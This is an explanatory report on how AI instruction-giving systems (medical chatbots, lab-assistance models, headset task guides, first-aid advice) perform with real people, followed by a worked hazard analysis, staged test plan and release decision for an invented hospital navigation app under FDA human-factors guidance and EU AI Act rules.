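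Part of the gap arose from what people told the chatbot. About half of the mistakes seemed to come from users leaving out important details, according to CNA's *Health advice from AI chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows*. One participant mentioned severe stomach pains but not where they were or how often they came, and the chatbot suggested indigestion instead of gallstones. The researchers studied only about 30 conversations in detail. If the one-half estimate comes from those, its 95 per cent interval runs from about a third to two-thirds.

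Participants also had trouble using the AI's answers. The right diagnosis often appeared in the conversation, but they did not always notice it or remember it at the end. University of Oxford's *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* (2026) reports that many replies combined good and bad recommendations, which users struggled to tell apart.

The models caused some of the failures themselves. Two participants described the same symptoms of bleeding on the brain, including a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. The chatbot advised the one who wrote "worst headache ever" to go to hospital, but advised the other, who wrote "terrible" headache, to lie down in a dark room. Another chatbot gave an emergency number with too few digits. Bean argues that users shouldn't have to know which symptoms to mention, and that a chatbot should ask follow-up questions as a doctor does.

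A test with simulated patients would probably have missed much of this. The researcher writing in Business Standard says that models often do extremely well in simulated conversations with other models. A language model playing the patient has the whole scenario in its prompt, can take in every line of a long reply, and tends to be too helpful. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) found that overly cooperative simulated customers made customer-service agents look more successful than they were with people. Basing simulated patients on real conversations should help. *SIM-UT* (2026) did this for medical chatbots in Kenya, South Africa and India, but warns that real conversations are longer and more varied, and that some failures will get through.

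The Oxford trial was itself a simulation, in which participants had no symptoms and doctors had already written down the relevant facts for them. Real patients could do worse, because they may not notice that their neck is stiff. They could also do better, because they can answer questions about their own pain that the scenario doesn't cover and have a much stronger reason to read the reply carefully. The trial did not measure the rate of harm, because nobody had to act on their choice. It included 1,298 people but only ten scenarios, which is a small sample of medical problems, just as 18 routes is a small sample of buildings.

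*A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (2026) tests an AI agent in the Google Health App with patients who have a real appointment coming up. They talk to the agent about what to ask and which parts of their medical history to mention. Using real patients avoids made-up symptoms. All three groups use an agent and differ only in its system prompt (its standing instructions), so the study can show which prompt works best but not whether patients would prepare just as well without an agent.

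### Novices in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models help beginners carry out laboratory work, whereas people in the medical trial only had to make a decision. The study was prompted by concerns that the models could help people acquire skills that can be misused. The 153 participants, most of them undergraduates, had little or no laboratory experience. They worked alone on five tasks in 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. Everyone could use the internet, and a randomly chosen 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The staff who assessed the work did not know who had used AI.

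In the AI group, 4 of 77 people (5.2 per cent) completed the three core tasks, compared with 5 of 76 (6.6 per cent) in the internet group. Experts and experienced forecasters had predicted 27 per cent for the AI group and 12 per cent for the internet group. A large effect had seemed likely because leading models outperform experts on written tests of laboratory knowledge and troubleshooting.

These nine completions are too few to estimate the size of the effect with much precision. The 95 per cent interval for the ratio of the two rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so AI could have cut the completion rate by three-quarters or more than doubled it. Hong and colleagues had planned the trial for much higher completion rates of 19 and 40 per cent. At the rates they observed, they estimate that the trial had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of completion.

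Hong and colleagues combined the results of all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that access to AI multiplies the chance of success on a typical task of this kind by about 1.4, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.74 to 2.62. If 30 per cent of beginners complete a task without AI, this implies that about 43 per cent would complete it with AI, though anything from 22 to 79 per cent is plausible. The researchers chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, which is a further reason for caution. Still, it is the best available summary of the trial, and it points to a modest benefit.

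The AI group also got further in tasks that they did not finish. For 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, a larger share of the AI group than of the comparison group completed the step. This is weaker evidence than 21 independent results would be, since anyone who drops out at one step also misses the later ones. Getting further can also be more dangerous than stopping early. A beginner whom an AI assistant has helped halfway through a wiring job may leave a live wire exposed, which could not happen if they had given up before opening the box. A safety study of physical instructions should therefore record the state in which people leave unfinished work.

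The results only partly support the explanation that poor manual skill caused the gap between the written tests and the trial. The researchers had expected the cell culture task to be difficult because people usually learn it from a mentor, but 55 per cent of the internet group completed it without AI. AI seemed to help most on this task, which 69 per cent of the AI group completed. The models did worse on a task that depended more on exact technical information, where they frequently gave wrong details. The AI group asked for materials sooner than the internet group, but was about as likely to ask for the right ones.

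Hong and colleagues think that beginners may not know enough to spot a wrong answer or to ask a good follow-up question. Most written tests don't measure this problem, because experts write the questions and use the technical terms. Some participants also made little use of the models, and 40 per cent of the AI group never uploaded a picture. But people who used the models more were no more likely to succeed at cell culture, the only task for which the researchers checked this. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because a video shows what the hands should do.

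Over the eight weeks, people in the AI group became less convinced that AI was helping them, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped. But in Shaw and Nave's puzzle experiments, the AI assistant made people more confident. The results may differ because a failed experiment is harder to overlook than a wrong answer to a puzzle.

### How human instructors step in

Newer systems watch a person through a camera in a headset or glasses and try to intervene when the person makes a mistake, which instructions written in advance can't do. *HoloAssist* shows how human instructors do this. Its 222 participants worked in 350 different pairs on 20 tasks, such as changing a camera battery or assembling furniture. One person did the task while wearing a headset, and the other watched the video remotely and gave spoken advice.

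The instructors often spoke when the other person seemed confused, before anything had gone wrong. They kept their advice short and referred to what the person could see, for example by saying that a button was on the other side of the device.

The critical mistakes interrupted within five seconds seem to have been those that would stop the task, not necessarily dangerous ones. They included inserting a controller or a tray wrongly, while the response to a dropped screw could wait. Five seconds is therefore a useful benchmark for keeping a task on track, but too slow for warning someone about to touch a hot pan.

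### Headset guidance in a kitchen

Ye, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested RegulAR, a headset assistant, with 12 people in a campus kitchen. Each person made a scented candle and microwaved scrambled eggs, using RegulAR for one task and a simpler assistant built on the same AI model for the other. The researchers deliberately left out some materials and added misleading ones, such as cocoa powder instead of pepper.

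RegulAR first turns the written instructions into a graph that shows which steps must come before others. Every five seconds, an AI model uses a few recent pictures from the headset to work out what the person is doing. If the graph shows that an earlier step is missing, the system reports an omission. The model also checks for slips (doing an action wrong, such as pouring liquid into the wrong container), modifications (using a different tool or ingredient) and additions (doing an extra action). The simpler assistant has the instructions as text but no graph.

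The table shows how well the two assistants recognised errors. The numbers found come from the detection rates that Ye and colleagues report.

| Type of error | Found by RegulAR | RegulAR's false alarms | Found by simpler assistant | Simpler assistant's false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Omission | 16 of 21 | 5 | 12 of 18 | 45 |
| Slip | 5 of 7 | 1 | 4 of 8 | 4 |
| Modification | 47 of 59 | 10 | 20 of 30 | 15 |
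| Addition | 20 of 22 | 10 | 16 of 16 | 17 |

Overall, RegulAR found 81 per cent of the errors and the simpler assistant found 72 per cent. They differed more in false alarms, with about 77 per cent of RegulAR's detections correct, compared with 39 per cent of the simpler assistant's. If most warnings are wrong, people soon learn to ignore even the correct ones.

The table lists 109 errors with RegulAR and 72 with the simpler assistant, but the system checks every five seconds and may count one long mistake several times. The totals therefore do not show which assistant led to fewer mistakes. To compare the assistants on safety, the researchers would need to count separate mistakes and record which ones people corrected in time.

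Participants rated RegulAR better for helping them recognise and recover from errors, and 10 of the 12 would choose it for future tasks. But six participants noticed that its interventions could come too late. With a check every five seconds, the model receives the pictures an average of 2.5 seconds after a mistake, and then needs time to respond. Most of the small actions in the HoloAssist recordings, such as pressing a button, take less than two seconds.

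A participant using the simpler assistant ruined the eggs by following its advice. The assistant lost track of which steps were done and kept suggesting milk. The participant kept adding it, though presumably aware of having added it before, and the mixture became far too thin. Repeating an instruction to take a medicine in the same way could cause an overdose.

RegulAR decides how prominent a warning should be by estimating how much of the task the error affects. Each affected action gets a value r, which is its importance multiplied by the risk, and the overall impact is

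I = 1 − (1 − r₁)(1 − r₂)…

Two affected actions with values of 0.3 and 0.2 give an impact of 1 − 0.7 × 0.8, or 0.44. Importance is the average of two scores between 0 and 1, one for how many later actions depend on this one and one for how far it is from the end of the task. This weighting makes sense for saving the dish, but not for preventing harm. Suppose the last action is to turn off the hob, in a task whose longest chain has ten links. No later action depends on it and it is one link from the end, so its importance is (0 + 0.1)/2, or 0.05. Even with the highest risk value of 1, turning the knob the wrong way would have an impact of only 0.05. If the person forgets the hob, no later step reveals the omission, though the display should still recommend turning it off as the next action. An assistant for dangerous tasks needs a separate measure of harm that doesn't depend on how much of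 the task is left.

### Cameras, scripts and volunteers

A camera's view can limit how well an AI system judges a person's progress through a task. *Vid2Coach* (2025) describes a system that turns cooking videos into spoken guidance for blind and low-vision people who wear camera glasses. Its developers tested how well it judged progress in recordings of blind and low-vision people cooking at home. For quick actions, such as adding a cup of flour, it was right for 53 per cent of the pictures from the glasses and 73 per cent of those from a sharper camera with a wider view. Cooks often turned their heads away from the bowl before the camera had caught the result. For slow changes, it was always right. Each of these figures seems to rest on only 15 pictures of a single action, so they are better evidence of the type of problem than of its size. *Vid2Coach* also reports a trial in which eight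 blind or low-vision people cooked in their own kitchens, with their own layout, lighting and pans. Testing in these conditions matters because the most common errors of another glasses-based assistant, described in *Egocentric Co-Pilot* (2026), included misreading the scene, especially in poor light or when the wearer's head moved quickly.

Developers can test instructions without a real kitchen by scripting a simulated user's mistakes, but people also make mistakes that nobody has scripted. *Interactive Visual Gym* (2026) compares ten types of scripted error in a virtual kitchen with what people did there without help. In 55 attempts, people made 112 errors that fitted the script and had 51 other problems. Thirty of those 51 were difficulties with the controls that would not occur in a real kitchen. Excluding them, the script missed 21 of 133 problems, or about 16 per cent. In nine of those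 21, somebody put food in an appliance and did not turn it on. The second most common scripted error was leaving food unattended while it cooked, which happened in 16 of the 55 attempts and can start a fire in a real kitchen. People may be more careless when nothing can burn, so the rate is probably lower in real cooking.

Some trials with real objects don't test how the AI system writes plans, which could be the most dangerous part of what it does. In *Guided Reality* (2025), everyone who did a given task got the same plan, which the system had written before the session. This allowed a fair comparison of two ways of showing the steps, but it could not reveal how often the system writes a bad plan. Participants are also often young and healthy. The 24 people in *Generative Tutorial* (2026), a study of AI-made pictures for physical tasks, came from university mailing lists and were aged 20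 to 32. They are unlikely to have the shaky hands or weak grip that can make a correct instruction hard to follow.

### First aid

In first aid, a correct instruction may fail because people can't carry it out. Emergency dispatchers tell callers how far to push down on the chest of someone whose heart has stopped. In *Cognitive limitations in depth estimation for dispatcher-assisted cardiopulmonary resuscitation*, Kim, Lee and colleagues found that people without medical training are poor at judging this depth, and that giving them a visual reference did not significantly help. These dispatchers are human, but an AI agent that gave the same depth would have the same problem, and a rater who compared its instruction with the medical guidelines would give it the top score.

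Better wording can help with some other parts of the task. In *Reducing cognitive load in dispatcher-assisted CPR*, a randomised simulation, untrained students recognised a cardiac arrest and started compressions faster with a shorter script that focused on actions. People wrote this script too, but a developer could run the same experiment with AI-written instructions and a training dummy, which can measure the depth and rate of compressions without risk to a patient.

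*Artificial Intelligence in cardiopulmonary resuscitation training* reviews 15 publications from 2019 to 2025 and finds that 14 were proofs of concept in an artificial setting. *Large Language Models in Cardiology* describes a test of the Bing chatbot's first-aid advice for a heart attack. In that test, 5 of 20 answers to questions from the United States contained incorrect advice, as did 9 of 20 answers to questions from India. These results are a good reason not to release the chatbot for first aid, but even a perfect score wouldn't have justified releasing it, because the test didn't show whether a frightened relative could follow the advice.

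### What carries over to navigation

None of these results can be used to correct a navigation score. In the medical trial, people did much worse than the model alone. HEAR's followers could compare their instructions with the building and work around some errors, but most people have no similar way to check a diagnosis. Adding a person to the test can therefore raise or lower the success rate, depending on whether that person can notice errors.

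The reasons for the failures are more useful than their size. An agent that writes a single set of directions needs little from the user, so missing information should matter less than in the medical trial. It becomes important once the agent holds a conversation. For example, a visitor to a hospital with three sets of lifts might write "I'm at the lifts" without saying which ones, and may not know that there are others. The next instruction depends on which lifts they mean, so it would be safer for the agent to ask what is written on the nearest sign than to guess.

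Long answers are a risk in navigation as well. If an agent offers two routes and mentions at the end that one has a steep ramp, a wheelchair user may set off before reading that far. "Turn left after 20 metres" may be accurate and still send people down the wrong corridor if they judge distance as badly as they judge the depth of chest compressions. Nobody in these trials tested that, but a developer could easily do so by giving half the followers a distance and the other half a landmark.

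The delays in the headset systems would matter even more for someone who is walking. At a normal pace of about 1.4 metres per second, a person covers 7 metres between checks five seconds apart. That is more than twice the 3-metre margin for success in the standard navigation test, and far enough to walk past a turning or onto a staircase. A navigation agent that relies on a camera to catch its own mistakes would need to check far more often near hazards.

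Both large trials also show why a navigation study should include a control group without the agent. If visitors to a building with good signs do just as well with the signs alone, an agent that gets 90 per cent of people to the right room adds nothing except occasional dangerous mistakes. A control group can also reveal a benefit. If 70 per cent of visitors find the room without the agent and some of the others wander into a loading bay, an agent with a few failures could still make the building safer.

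### How quickly the results go out of date

By the time *Nature Medicine* published the medical trial, OpenAI had phased out the version of its model used in the study, a company spokesperson told the New York Times in an article carried by CNA. The spokesperson added that current ChatGPT models are about six times more likely to ask a follow-up question. In the laboratory trial, the AI group got access to GPT-5 when it came out on 7 August 2025, about two weeks before the last session. Hong and colleagues published their results six months later and warn against using them to estimate what the most capable systems can do.

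OpenAI's figures come from its own data. Asking more questions would also not fix everything. If missing information caused half of the mistakes in naming the condition, and better questions would have prevented all of those, the success rate would rise from 34.5 to about 67 per cent, still far below the 95 per cent that the models reached alone. Closing the remaining gap would depend on whether newer models also write answers that people understand and remember.

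Newer systems don't seem to have solved the problem of choosing the right action either. *CARE-Bench* (2026) cites a 2026 study in which ChatGPT Health recommended care that was not urgent enough in 51.6 per cent of clear emergencies. That study used written cases and no human users, so it shows a serious weakness in the product itself but can't replace a new trial with people.

Researchers may not know which model they tested. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) describes a test of OpenAI's "chat-latest", a name that points to whichever version the company currently offers. Repeating the test a month later under that name may mean testing a different model. Small updates can also matter. *SIM-UT* describes reducing unsafe behaviour by adding rules to the prompt and changing the software around the model, and recommends checking these fixes again whenever the model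 changes.

Some findings from a trial stay valid longer than others. A rate of wrong answers can be out of date within months, because it depends mostly on the model. How people describe a problem or read a reply changes more slowly, though it can shift when the agent asks better questions or people get used to chatbots. The limits of the human body hardly change at all. If untrained people can't judge how far they are pushing down on a chest, a new language model that states the same target depth more clearly won't help, so a developer can rely on that finding for much longer than on the model's error rate.

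## What to re-test under deployment conditions

A test plan for deployment should start with the ways a wrong instruction could hurt somebody. Repeating every earlier trial in every building would cost more than most developers can afford, and they would learn nothing about injuries from much of it. The example here is a phone app that guides visitors through a large hospital. A visitor types the name of a ward or clinic, the app estimates the phone's position from wireless signals, and a language model writes directions from a map of the building. The app and all figures for the hospital are invented.

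### Hazard analysis

Makers of medical devices have long experience with this problem, because a nurse who misreads an infusion pump can kill a patient even when the pump works perfectly. *Applying Human Factors and Usability Engineering to Medical Devices* (2016), non-binding guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration, advises manufacturers to list everything users have to do and identify the critical tasks, where a mistake or omission could cause serious harm. A route app for visitors probably isn't a medical device, but the method carries over well.

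The FDA advises manufacturers to rank mistakes by the severity of the harm they could cause, because the probability of a mistake is very hard to estimate and many mistakes are discovered only when someone watches people use the device. Some engineers instead multiply scores for severity, frequency and difficulty of detection. On ten-point scales, a rare fatal mistake might score 10 × 1 × 4 = 40 and a common trivial one 2 × 8 × 4 = 64, so the engineers would address the trivial one first.

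A hazard list for the hospital app might begin like this:

| What the visitor does | Wrong instruction | Possible harm | Could the visitor notice in time? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves the building | Sends the visitor out through the ambulance bay | Severe: a vehicle hits the visitor | Probably not, because the door looks like any other exit |
| Goes to the emergency department with chest pain | Names an entrance that closes at night | Severe: treatment starts late | Only at the locked door |
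| Takes a lift | Names the lift that emergency teams use | Severe, for a patient: the team has to wait | Probably not |
| Changes floors | Sends someone with a walking stick down the back stairs | Serious: a fall | Yes, but some will try the stairs anyway |
| Walks along a corridor | Leaves out a steep ramp | Serious for a frail visitor: a fall | Usually, unless they are looking at the phone |
| Finds a room | Gives the wrong floor | Minor: lost time | Yes, from the door number |

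The first five tasks are critical. The ambulance bay and the emergency lift need the most testing, because the harm is severe and nothing warns the visitor.

The lift is on the list because an instruction can hurt someone other than the person who follows it. *Principles and Guidelines for Evaluating Social Robot Navigation Algorithms* (Francis, Pérez-D'Arpino et al., 2023) recommends evaluating robots in the context where they will work. It gives the example of a hospital robot bringing an emergency drug to a doctor, where arriving matters more than politeness. A visitor whom the app sends into that robot's path could delay the drug and endanger the patient waiting for it.

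The FDA describes two ways to build such a list. Failure mode and effects analysis starts from each task and identifies what could go wrong, while fault tree analysis starts from a harm and works back to its possible causes. If an ambulance hits a visitor, the map may have marked the bay as a public exit, the app may have located the phone one door too far along, or the language model may have described a shortcut that doesn't exist. Each cause needs its own test. The FDA also recommends collecting known problems with similar products. In a hospital, the porters and reception staff can probably name the junctions where visitors already go wrong.

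### Removing hazards before the test

The FDA repeats an order of preference from an international risk management standard. Designing the hazard out is best, followed by adding a protective mechanism, and then by giving people information, such as a warning. For the ambulance bay, the developer could delete the door from the map given to the language model. The model might still invent an exit there, so a separate program could check every finished text against the map and block any that mentions a door outside the route. The least preferred option would be a sentence telling visitors not to use the ambulance doors.

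The sentence works only if the visitor reads it at the right moment and remembers it. Developers of an agent that writes text will be tempted to start with it anyway, because adding it to a prompt takes a minute. When a manufacturer claims to have dealt with a risk by rewriting the instructions, the FDA does not accept the claim without new test data showing that the rewritten version works. The same rule is sensible for AI-written directions.

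IEC/IEEE 82079-1, the international standard for instructions for use, sets general principles for product instructions, such as writing for a defined group of readers. An editor can check a printed manual against these principles before anybody relies on it. But the hospital app writes a new text for each visitor, so people can check only a sample, and software has to check the rest.

### Four stages

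Each stage of testing exposes more people to the system with less supervision than the stage before, so each needs conditions for starting and stopping.

| Stage | Start when | Pause or stop when |
|---|---|---|
| Simulator with staged hazards | The hospital's safety officer has reviewed the hazard list | An instruction leads into a hazard zone: fix the cause and run every route again |
| Supervised walks with an escort | The same version of the app has passed the simulator stage | An escort has to prevent serious harm: close that route until the cause is known. Somebody gets hurt: stop all walks |
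| Limited pilot with ordinary visitors | The developer has explained and dealt with every serious error from the walks | A serious near miss involves an instruction: close that route. An instruction contributes to an injury: suspend the pilot |
| Release with incident reporting | The pilot has met its criteria, and hospital staff can switch the app off at any hour | Injuries reach a number set in advance, or an investigation traces one serious case to an instruction |

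The simulator has to allow continuous movement so the developer can stage hazards such as an ambulance driving into the bay. The FDA also puts simulated-use testing before actual-use testing, so a device is reasonably safe before anyone depends on it. Actual-use testing is necessary when a simulation can't reproduce the setting. The FDA's example is a home dialysis machine, which people may use quite differently at home than in a conference room.

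During the supervised walks, the escort should stay a few steps behind and speak only to prevent harm, because any other hint would work like HEAR's Check button. The FDA rules out asking participants to think aloud in a final test, because people don't do that in normal use. Participants should be free to read signs or ask a nurse, and should get no training if real visitors will get none.

After the walks, the researcher asks about every error and close call, the FDA's term for a mistake the user corrects before it does harm. The interview can't replace observation, because people miss some of their own errors. But a participant who made no mistake may point out a phrase that nearly misled them.

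Sometimes the test itself causes an error. A participant may go through a staff-only door because the escort behind them is wearing a hospital badge. The FDA accepts the test as an explanation for an error, but if many errors in a report are explained this way, the test was probably too unlike real use, and the manufacturer may have to repeat it.

The pilot should begin on a few routes in the daytime, with staff posted at the worst hazards. A randomly chosen half of the visitors should get only the ordinary signs. Even a pilot somewhat overstates how well the system will work in regular use. The FDA warns that people in clinical studies usually get more supervision than later users will.

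### What 15 people can show

For the final test before release, the FDA recommends at least 15 people from each distinct group of users. Groups are distinct if they do different tasks with the device or have characteristics that would probably change how they use it. The hospital app might have five groups: wheelchair users, people who walk unsteadily, blind and low-vision visitors, people who read little English, and everyone else. The test would then need at least 75 participants, none of whom should work for the developer.

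The FDA calls 15 people a practical minimum. The number comes largely from an experiment that Faulkner published in 2003, in which 60 people with different levels of experience used the same software. Faulkner then drew 100 samples of 5 people and 100 samples of 15 from the results. The samples of 5 found 86 per cent of the known problems on average, but the worst found only 55 per cent. The samples of 15 found 97 per cent on average, and the worst found 90 per cent. The FDA cautions that the chance of running into a problem varies a lot between users and between problems.

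These percentages count the kinds of problem found, not how often each would occur. If a phrase misleads one visitor in five, the chance that at least one of 15 independent participants will go wrong is 96 per cent. If it misleads one in 20, the chance is 54 per cent, and for one in 1,000 it is 1.5 per cent. Fifteen people are therefore enough to find directions that confuse many people, but almost useless for estimating injury rates. If all 15 finish unharmed, the true rate of harm could still be 18 per cent.

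The FDA doesn't use these tests to estimate rates, and it doesn't want a numerical pass mark. Slides from the National Academies give an example of an unacceptable criterion, that 90 per cent of first-time users can program an infusion pump in under five minutes. Manufacturers had tried to exploit such targets by beating them without explaining the risk from the failures they observed. If 14 of 15 wheelchair users reach the clinic and the last one ends up at the top of a staircase, a score of 93 per cent leaves out the most important result.

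A developer of a route app also needs numbers, because "most people got there" is too vague to compare the app with the signs on the wall. It seems best to keep the two kinds of criterion separate. Each error that could cause serious harm needs an explanation and a remedy, however rare it is, while success rates and delays can have numerical limits if the sample is large enough.

The FDA issued the latest version of its guidance, *Applying Human Factors and Usability Engineering to Medical Devices*, in August 2026. According to Research Collective, a human-factors consultancy, the FDA lists three changes: new definitions, a revised section on documentation, and the removal of an outline for reports. Sample size is not among them, so the minimum of 15 appears to stand. Emergo by UL's *FDA updates landmark human factors guidance* also describes the core expectations as unchanged, including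 tests with representative users from each distinct group.

### What to test again

The table lists what the developer should re-test in the hospital even if earlier studies went well. The pass criteria are proposals, and the developer and the hospital should agree on their own before the first walk so that the results don't influence them.

| Re-test | Reason | Measure | Pass criterion |
|---|---|---|---|
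| Changed or unfamiliar places | Earlier tests used familiar buildings where nothing moved | Success rate on routes with a moved landmark or a closed corridor, compared with unchanged routes | No more than 10 points lower, and no entry into a hazard zone |
| Positioning and sensor errors | Simulators start every follower at exactly the right spot | Instructions after the developer shifts the reported position by 5 metres, 10 metres and one floor | The app asks for a landmark or gives a route that is safe from both positions |
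| Each intended user group | An average can hide a group that the app fails | Serious errors on critical tasks, with at least 15 people per group | No serious error without an explanation and a tested remedy |
| Time pressure and distraction | Paid followers at a desk have nowhere to be | Near misses on walks with a deadline and a phone call | No serious near miss without a tested remedy |
| The actual device | A phone is smaller and slower than a desktop screen | Time at which each instruction appears, and whether people read it on the stairs | Every instruction appears before the turn, and none requires reading on stairs |
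| Missing goal feedback | A Check button lets people try again | Place where followers first believe that they have arrived | The target success rate is met at that first stop |
| Error warnings | A wrong highlight can turn people away from a correct phrase | Gap between how often people follow right and wrong instructions | The gap is wider with warnings, and people follow correct critical steps as often as before |
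| Long-term reliance | Most trials last less than an hour | Share of harmless planted errors that regular visitors follow in weeks 1 and 8 | An increase of no more than 10 points |
| Every model update | The text changes, and the errors may change with it | Automatic checks on all critical routes, then walks wherever a critical step has changed | No new instruction into a hazard zone, and no serious error on the walks |

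Some of these criteria need many walks. If the true success rate is 90 per cent on both changed and unchanged routes, it takes about 140 walks on each type of route to have an 80 per cent chance of showing that the difference is under 10 points. Showing that it is under 5 points would take about 565 of each. The safety criteria in the same rows don't depend on these numbers, since one instruction that sends someone into the ambulance bay is enough to fail.

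Positioning errors are easy to test. The developer can feed the app a false position, such as the third floor when the visitor is on the second. The developer can do most of the testing without followers, by checking whether the resulting route is safe from the true starting point. Escorted walks are then needed only for the false positions that seem safe in this check.

Reliance on the app takes the longest to test. Dialysis patients typically come to hospital three times a week, so they would make about 24 visits in eight weeks, which is long enough for using the app to become a habit. The researchers would plant a few harmless errors, such as a detour past the chapel, early and late in that period. Participants have to agree to this in advance, which will make them more suspicious than other visitors. The rate at which they follow the errors will therefore be too low, but an increase between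 the first and last week would still be a warning.

### Model updates

FDA's *Content of Human Factors Information in Medical Device Marketing Submissions* (2026) gives a procedure for deciding how much new evidence a modified device needs. The manufacturer first considers whether the change affects the user interface, users, uses, environment, training or labelling. If it affects none of these, a short statement is enough. Otherwise, the manufacturer considers whether the change affects any critical task and, only if it does, whether to submit a new test with users.

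In one of the FDA's examples, a company improves the algorithm that detects lesions in the gut but leaves the doctors' screen unchanged, so the change needs only the short statement. In the hospital app, the sentences that the language model writes are the part of the interface that visitors act on, so a new model can change every instruction at once, even if the screen stays the same. This is closer to another of the FDA's examples, in which the programmer for an implanted infusion pump gets a touchscreen and new menus. The FDA expects a full report with a new user test for that change.

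A full test after each update would be impractical if updates arrive every few weeks. The FDA allows manufacturers to limit a new test to the tasks that a change affects, and the developer of a route app can largely automate such a test. The developer generates directions for every critical route with the old and the new model, and a program compares both sets with the map. Escorted walks are necessary only where a critical step has changed. Since a language model can write a different text each time, one run per route is not enough. An error that occurs in 1 per cent of texts has about a 10 per cent chance of appearing in ten runs and a 95 per cent chance in 300. Running each of 50 critical routes 300 times produces 15,000 texts, which software can screen far more easily than people can.

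If another company supplies the language model, the app should call a fixed version so that the supplier can't replace the model after testing.

### The release decision for the hospital app

Suppose that the 75 participants each take four walks, for a total of 300, and that two results stand out.

Three of the 15 visitors who read little English head for the ambulance bay, and their escorts stop them. The app had told them to leave "through the double doors after the café", but there are two pairs of double doors. Two of the three believe they followed the directions correctly. The developer moves the route to the main entrance, and the hospital fits a keypad to the ambulance doors. Then 15 new people from the same group take the new route, and none goes wrong. If the changes had achieved nothing and one in five people still made the mistake, the chance of this result would have been about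 4 per cent. If the changes had only reduced the rate to one in 20, the chance would have been 46 per cent. The re-test is good evidence of an improvement, but the keypad is a better reason to expect visitors to stay out of the bay.

Escorts have to step in for six of the 15 blind and low-vision participants, mostly because the app gets their location wrong by a few metres close to a staircase. The developer cannot fix this quickly.

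The pilot then covers 6,000 visitors, half with the app and half with only the signs. With the app, 93 per cent reach their destination without help, compared with 85 per cent of the others. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference runs from about 6 to 10 points, so the benefit is clear. Nobody gets hurt in either group, but by the rule of three, the injury rate with the app could still be as high as 1 in 1,000. The hospital's records suggest a rate of about 1 in 20,000 for visitors in general, so the pilot can't show that the app is as safe as the signs.

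A release limited to daytime journeys on the routes that passed seems defensible on this evidence. Requests for the emergency department would get a fixed text that the hospital has approved, and blind and low-vision visitors would get a call to a volunteer. The FDA expects a manufacturer who doesn't design for a limitation to state clearly which abilities the device requires, but a line in the terms of use won't keep blind visitors from trying the app, so the app has to offer the volunteer aloud when it starts. Night journeys would wait for a night pilot, because entrances close and fewer staff are around to help.

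The case for release depends on physical or software controls for the severe hazards. If only a sentence of warning, rather than the keypad and the map check, kept visitors out of the ambulance bay, saving some people a few minutes would not be worth the risk. A hospital that requires proof that the app is no more dangerous than signs should refuse even the limited release, because no pilot of realistic size can provide that proof.

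### Incident monitoring

At 1,000 guided journeys a day, the app will guide 60,000 in two months. If the old rate of 1 injury in 20,000 journeys still applies, about three visitors will get hurt even if the app causes no injuries. A rule to withdraw the app after any injury would therefore remove a harmless app 95 per cent of the time. The hospital could instead set the limit at seven injuries in 60,000 journeys, which a harmless app would reach only 3 per cent of the time. But an app that doubled the injury rate would reach that limit only 39 per cent of the time, and one that tripled it would do so 79 per cent of the time.

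Counting alone is therefore a weak safeguard, and the hospital should investigate each case. To make this possible, the developer has to keep the text the visitor received, the reported position, and the versions of the map and the model. A single case can justify closing the route if the records show that the app sent the visitor to where the injury happened.

Reports should come from several sources. The FDA considers it inadequate to rely on users' own accounts of how they used a device at home, because these can be incomplete or wrong. The hospital can add reports from porters and security staff, and the app's records can show where people turn round suddenly or abandon a route. If ten visitors a week turn back at the same door, the developer can look for the problem and fix it before anybody gets hurt.

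### Which systems the European rules cover

The European Union's AI Act has rules for testing high-risk AI systems in real-world conditions before release. Under the Act, a system is high-risk if it is intended for a use listed in Annex III, such as recruitment or the triage of emergency patients. A system is also high-risk if it is a product, or a safety component of a product, covered by the laws listed in Annex I, and those laws require an outside body to assess the product.

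The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending law in force since 27 July, extends the rules on testing high-risk systems outside an official sandbox, which is a test scheme supervised by the authorities. Developers may run such tests if the systems fall under Annex III or under the product laws in Section A of Annex I, such as those on toys and lifts. The extension to products is new, according to the law firm Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI*. For products in Section B, such as cars and aircraft, each member state decides whether to allow these tests and, if it does, must require a test plan that the developer agrees with an authority. The new provisions apply from 2 August 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation extending real-world testing*.

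The hospital app probably falls outside these rules. Annex III doesn't list directions for visitors. Under the amended Act, a system is a safety component if its failure would endanger health, but not if it only assists users in ways unrelated to safety. William Fry's *EU publishes draft guidelines on classification of high risk AI systems* gives the example of software that makes a gas appliance burn more efficiently, which counts as a safety component, whatever its maker calls it, because a failure could cause a fire. Although a wrong turn into an ambulance bay also endangers health, the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex I* (2026) confine this part of the category to AI systems that affect the safety of products, and an app on a visitor's own phone isn't part of a lift or a wheelchair. The answer could be different if the same software steered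 a powered wheelchair. The guidelines are still a draft, so a developer would need legal advice on a borderline case.

If the Act does not cover the app, the Act's testing rules neither require a pilot nor prevent one. The developer also would not have to report injuries under the European Union's *Article 73*, which requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents. The Act's definition includes incidents to which an AI system leads "directly or indirectly". The word "indirectly" matters because instructions cause harm only through what a person does with them. The duty starts on 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and on 2 August 2028 for those linked to products, according to Latvia's central bank, Latvijas Banka. The law firm Jones Walker (2025) reports that deadlines range from 2 to 15 days, depending on the incident.

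A hospital can write similar deadlines into its contract with the developer. It could also adapt the form in the European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* so that cases from several hospitals are comparable.

### Cost and risk of field tests

Field tests are expensive and expose participants to the hazards being tested, though the cost is easy to overestimate. In the hospital example, the 90 participants, including the 15 in the re-test, would each need about two hours, and so would their escorts. At $30 an hour, that comes to about $11,000, plus the developer's own time. The pilot costs more, mainly because of the staff posted at hazards. A small company can spend less by releasing the app for fewer routes or groups, since each one requires more testing.

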